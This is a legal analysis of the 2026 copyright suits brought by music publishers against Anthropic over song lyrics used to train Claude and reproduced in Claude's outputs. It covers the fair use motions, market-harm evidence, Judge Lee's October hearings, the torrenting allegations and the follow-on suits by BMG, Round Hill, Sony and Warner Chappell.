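The publishers asked for partial summary judgment on 23 March. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed all 499 songs in the first suit, through training and through Claude's answers, and that fair use excused neither. Anthropic responded with its own motion on 20 April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the motion asked her to rule that the training was fair use and argued that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers.

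The parties hardly dispute the copying; they are arguing about why Anthropic did it. Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale* (2026) reported that Anthropic admits it trained at least one Claude model on data containing lyrics to at least 100 of the songs.

Anthropic says it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, to teach Claude how language works. It compared this to people absorbing the themes of what they read (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*). The publishers want Judge Lee to look only at what Anthropic did with lyrics. They say Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics on request.

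Both sides rely on a declaration by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that the company had "no interest" in these songs specifically and that similar works are "fungible" for the model's purposes. The publishers argue that Anthropic therefore cannot connect their lyrics to Claude's skill at coding or mathematics, and so cannot show a transformative use. Anthropic argues that the declaration shows nobody collected the lyrics in order to reproduce them. It made the same point in a September brief about the publishers' amended claims, apparently in the second suit, where it called lyrics "a byproduct" of assembling a large and diverse set of text, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

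The result may depend on which of these Judge Lee treats as the use. If it is training on text in general, Judge Alsup's and Judge Chhabria's rulings both favour Anthropic. If it is training on lyrics in particular, the publishers have evidence that the book authors lacked. They say that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs for their investigators. They also say that Anthropic's human reviewers, while refining the model, chose answers with accurate lyrics over answers with mistakes. The second allegation is more damaging on the question of purpose, because it concerns what Anthropic rewarded and not just what Claude memorized.

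Anthropic replies that the publishers' own agents prompted many of these answers, and that it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them. The publishers cite court decisions that treat copies given to a copyright owner's investigator as infringing. They also list songs that they say Claude still reproduced after they sued, including "White Christmas" and "Dog Days Are Over".

### The evidence on market harm

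The publishers describe three kinds of harm. The most direct is to the market for lyrics themselves. They license lyrics to LyricFind and Musixmatch, which supply search engines and other sites, and Claude has answered the same requests for lyrics without a licence. This is their best argument, though it weakens to the extent that the guardrails work.

Their second argument is market dilution, the theory that Judge Chhabria thought would often defeat fair use. The publishers cite the streaming service Deezer, which estimated that by January 2026 it was receiving more than 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day and that such tracks made up 3 per cent of streams. Streaming services generally pay rights holders from a shared pool, so each stream of an AI song reduces everyone else's share.

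Deezer's count has only a weak link to Claude, because Deezer counted finished recordings and Claude writes only the words. At the first hearing, the publishers' lawyer Matt Oppenheim said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That is roughly 660 a day, or about one in ninety of the tracks Deezer was counting, even if every request had led to a released song. Anthropic also quotes Universal, which told investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". The publishers can answer that courts also consider harm to potential markets, and what would happen if every AI company did the same.

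The third kind of harm is to the market for training licences. In their *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the RIAA, the record industry's trade body, and other music groups say that a workable market already exists. They say this removes "the danger of circularity", the risk that an owner could defeat any fair use defence by claiming the lost fee for the disputed use as harm. Anthropic says the publishers have no right to claim such a market, which was also Judge Alsup's view. The two licensees that the publishers name, Udio and KLAY, make music, so those deals are weak evidence of what a general text model's developer would pay for lyrics.

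### Whether the source of the copies is in dispute

The publishers do not ask for a ruling on piracy in the first suit because Judge Lee had kept the issue out of that case. None of the headings in their March motion mentions torrenting. The publishers still trace the training copies to the web and to the datasets Common Crawl and The Pile.

The publishers do stress that these datasets contain unauthorised copies, and The Pile includes the pirated Books3 collection. But they use this to show that Anthropic copied the lyrics without permission, and do not treat the acquisition as a separate wrong.

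Four of their supporters, including the Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild, went further. Their *Amicus brief* (2026) has a section arguing that "unauthorized ingestion and storage" cannot be excused as transformative. This argument is close to Judge Alsup's reasoning about the library. However, outside groups cannot add a claim to a lawsuit, so Judge Lee does not need to address it.

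Anthropic also has supporters, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and several copyright professors. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which lists the briefs, discloses that its author took part in a professors' brief supporting Anthropic. That involvement is relevant when weighing the blog's description of the second suit as an attempt at "Bartz II".

### The hearings of 21 and 30 October

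The first hearing lasted all day, and Judge Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence. She said that "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked the publishers to explain how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim that demand for their songs was under threat. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other language model.

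In her mash-up remark, the judge was apparently doubting one argument in the publishers' motion, which compared Claude's mixtures of existing lyrics to unlicensed commercial remixes. She could doubt that argument and still find that Claude infringes when it recites a whole song.

Nine days later, Judge Lee was impatient with Anthropic. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called its fair use arguments "slippery" and spoke of an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue. The categories matter because the publishers object to several kinds of output: exact lyrics that users requested, lyrics that appeared when users wanted something else, altered versions, and new lyrics that compete with human songwriters. She had already wondered at the first hearing how to "slice and dice" the case, and she may be considering whether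 each category needs its own answer.

Neither set of remarks is a decision. Judges often test the side they expect to favour, and these are a few phrases from long arguments. But the second hearing suggests one risk for Anthropic. Because the company has to prove fair use, any question it leaves unanswered can count against it, as one did in *Bartz*.

### What a ruling would do to the second suit

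If Judge Lee finds the training fair, Anthropic will argue that the ruling also defeats the training claim over 20,517 songs in the second suit. The publishers could reply that the songs are different and the Claude models newer, but their theory and the judge are the same. Most of the remaining potential damages would then come from the acquisition claim, which could bring at most $107.1 million on the present list of 714 songs. The output claim would add to that only if the publishers fixed it after the November dismissal.

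Such a ruling would concern lyrics that Anthropic gathered mainly from the web and used in commercial models, so it would not settle whether downloading books from LibGen and PiLiMi was lawful. Anthropic would still have to show what it used those books for under Judge Chhabria's approach. Judge Alsup's approach would not let a good purpose for training excuse a permanent library.

The ruling could still give clues about the publishers' piracy claim. If Judge Lee considers each use in the first suit separately and asks Anthropic to justify each one, her reasoning will somewhat resemble Judge Alsup's. If she judges every intermediate copy by the final product, the piracy claim will look less secure.

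A ruling against Anthropic on training would make the acquisition claim much less necessary, because every torrented song is also covered by a training claim in one of the two suits. The publishers would still have reasons to pursue the acquisition claim, since Amodei and Mann face only the torrenting counts and an appeals court might later reverse the training ruling.

If Anthropic lost, the downloads would also remain undecided, but they would be harder to defend. How much harder would depend on why it lost. If it lost because Claude recited lyrics to the public, Anthropic could argue that research models used only inside the company did not. A ruling against it on market dilution would be harder to limit to lyrics from the web, but Anthropic could still argue that an unreleased model does not flood any market.

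Judge Lee could also reach a mixed result, for example by ruling that the training was fair use but the recited lyrics were not, or she could leave disputed facts to a jury. A jury trial would delay any effect on the second suit.

A finding of fair use in the first suit would bind the *Concord* plaintiffs but not the other publishers suing Anthropic, because they are not parties to that suit, though it would probably persuade the same judge. If Anthropic lost, the other publishers could ask the court to hold the company to the result once it was final, since Anthropic had its chance to argue the point.

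### The publishers that followed

BMG sued Anthropic in March 2026, Round Hill on 17 August, and Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell together on 28 August. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* reports that a music holdings company sued in October, accusing Anthropic of "pirating songs from the internet". That phrase could mean torrenting or merely copying from websites.

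| Plaintiffs | Defendants | Works | Piracy allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concord, Universal and ABKCO (second suit) | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | 714 torrented; 20,517 in training and output | Separate counts for torrenting |
| BMG | Anthropic | 493 | Books from LibGen and PiLiMi |
| Round Hill | Anthropic | 500 | Books from LibGen and PiLiMi |
| Sony and Warner Chappell | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | "Hundreds or more" torrented; tens of thousands in training and output | Separate list of torrented works |
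| Music holdings company | Anthropic | Not reported | Unclear |

The description of the BMG and Round Hill suits comes from Anthropic's *Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026), in which the company asked Judge Lee to take over Round Hill's case from Judge Charles Breyer. Anthropic called Round Hill's claims "virtually identical" to the earlier ones and noted that Round Hill relied on evidence from the *Concord* suits, including for its torrenting allegations. According to Anthropic, BMG and Round Hill say it collected lyrics from several sources, including the torrented books, Common Crawl and The Pile.

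Anthropic also gave a total of 22,223 works for the two *Concord* suits and BMG's. That figure is the sum of four lists (499, 714, 20,517 and 493) and counts the 714 torrented songs twice. Removing those duplicates leaves 21,509, and the number of different songs is lower still because BMG's list overlaps with the others. Sony and Warner name "Eye of the Tiger", which is also among the 714, so adding their songs to the total would count some twice.

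### What Sony and Warner added

Sony and Warner use the same law firm as the *Concord* publishers, Oppenheim + Zebrak, and their complaint has much the same structure. They filed it seven months later, when they had more material to draw on.

The most important addition is an admission by Mann, who, unlike Anthropic and Amodei, had filed an answer in the second *Concord* suit. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) quotes that answer, in which Mann said that he had discussed acquiring LibGen with Amodei and that "Dr. Amodei approved" the torrenting. Until then, the publishers' evidence of approval was Mann's deposition. The answer binds Mann but not Amodei, who can still give a different account, but it makes the LibGen approval much harder to contest. It does not cover PiLiMi or resolve whether approving a download is direct infringement,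 and the word "approved" fits Amodei's argument that doing so is contributory infringement at most.

Sony and Warner also challenge Anthropic's denial that it trained commercial models on the torrented books. They allege that Anthropic trained a research model on text from LibGen or PiLiMi, used such a model to generate synthetic data, and then trained a commercial Claude model on that data. They also allege that Anthropic used such a research model to provide feedback to a commercial one. If this is true, the denial is literally accurate but leaves out a way the books influenced Claude. Sony and Warner state both allegations as fact and cite no source for either. Proving them could also help Anthropic by showing that it downloaded the books for training.

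Sony and Warner also put more emphasis on licensed lyric sites, alleging that Anthropic scraped Musixmatch and LyricFind in violation of the sites' terms. They argue that lyrics on such sites are not free to take, because the sites pay to display them. Breaking a website's terms does not by itself infringe copyright, and any contract claim would normally belong to the site. But the allegation lets the publishers argue that Anthropic wrongly acquired the web lyrics too. If a court accepted that, an acquisition claim could cover tens of thousands of songs instead of hundreds. No court has yet extended Judge Alsup's reasoning about pirate libraries that far.

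Sony and Warner call the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement too small to deter a company they value at $2 trillion, and they want up to $150,000 for each song that Anthropic wilfully infringed. *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejected the allegations and again cited *Bartz* as support for training.

### How far the acquisition claim has become standard

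By September 2026, Anthropic faced five music copyright suits, and the plaintiffs in four of them alleged that it had torrented songbooks. The exception was the first *Concord* suit, where Judge Lee had refused to allow the allegation.

Music publishers have generally not built their cases around the pirate-library claim. Only the two groups represented by Oppenheim + Zebrak list the torrented songs separately and sue the founders, and those songs are a small part of the total in both suits. No music publisher has sued over the downloads alone.

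The allegation spread quickly partly because plaintiffs can make it with little work from the *Bartz* record and the pirate libraries' public catalogues. For the same reason, the four suits are not independent evidence of it. Sony and Warner offer no more proof of uploading than the *Concord* publishers did.

Anthropic has not tried to have the claim dismissed early. PayAuthors reported that Anthropic's October motion against BMG did not challenge the claims over copying for training. On the output claim, Anthropic pointed out that all six of BMG's examples of infringing answers came from a 2023 declaration by the *Concord* publishers' investigator.

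Later plaintiffs may have more trouble with the three-year limit. If the limit runs from the *Atlantic* article of August 2023, it expired in August 2026, the month Round Hill, Sony and Warner sued, so the exact dates could matter. A publisher that sues now would need a court to accept a later starting point, such as the *Bartz* complaint.
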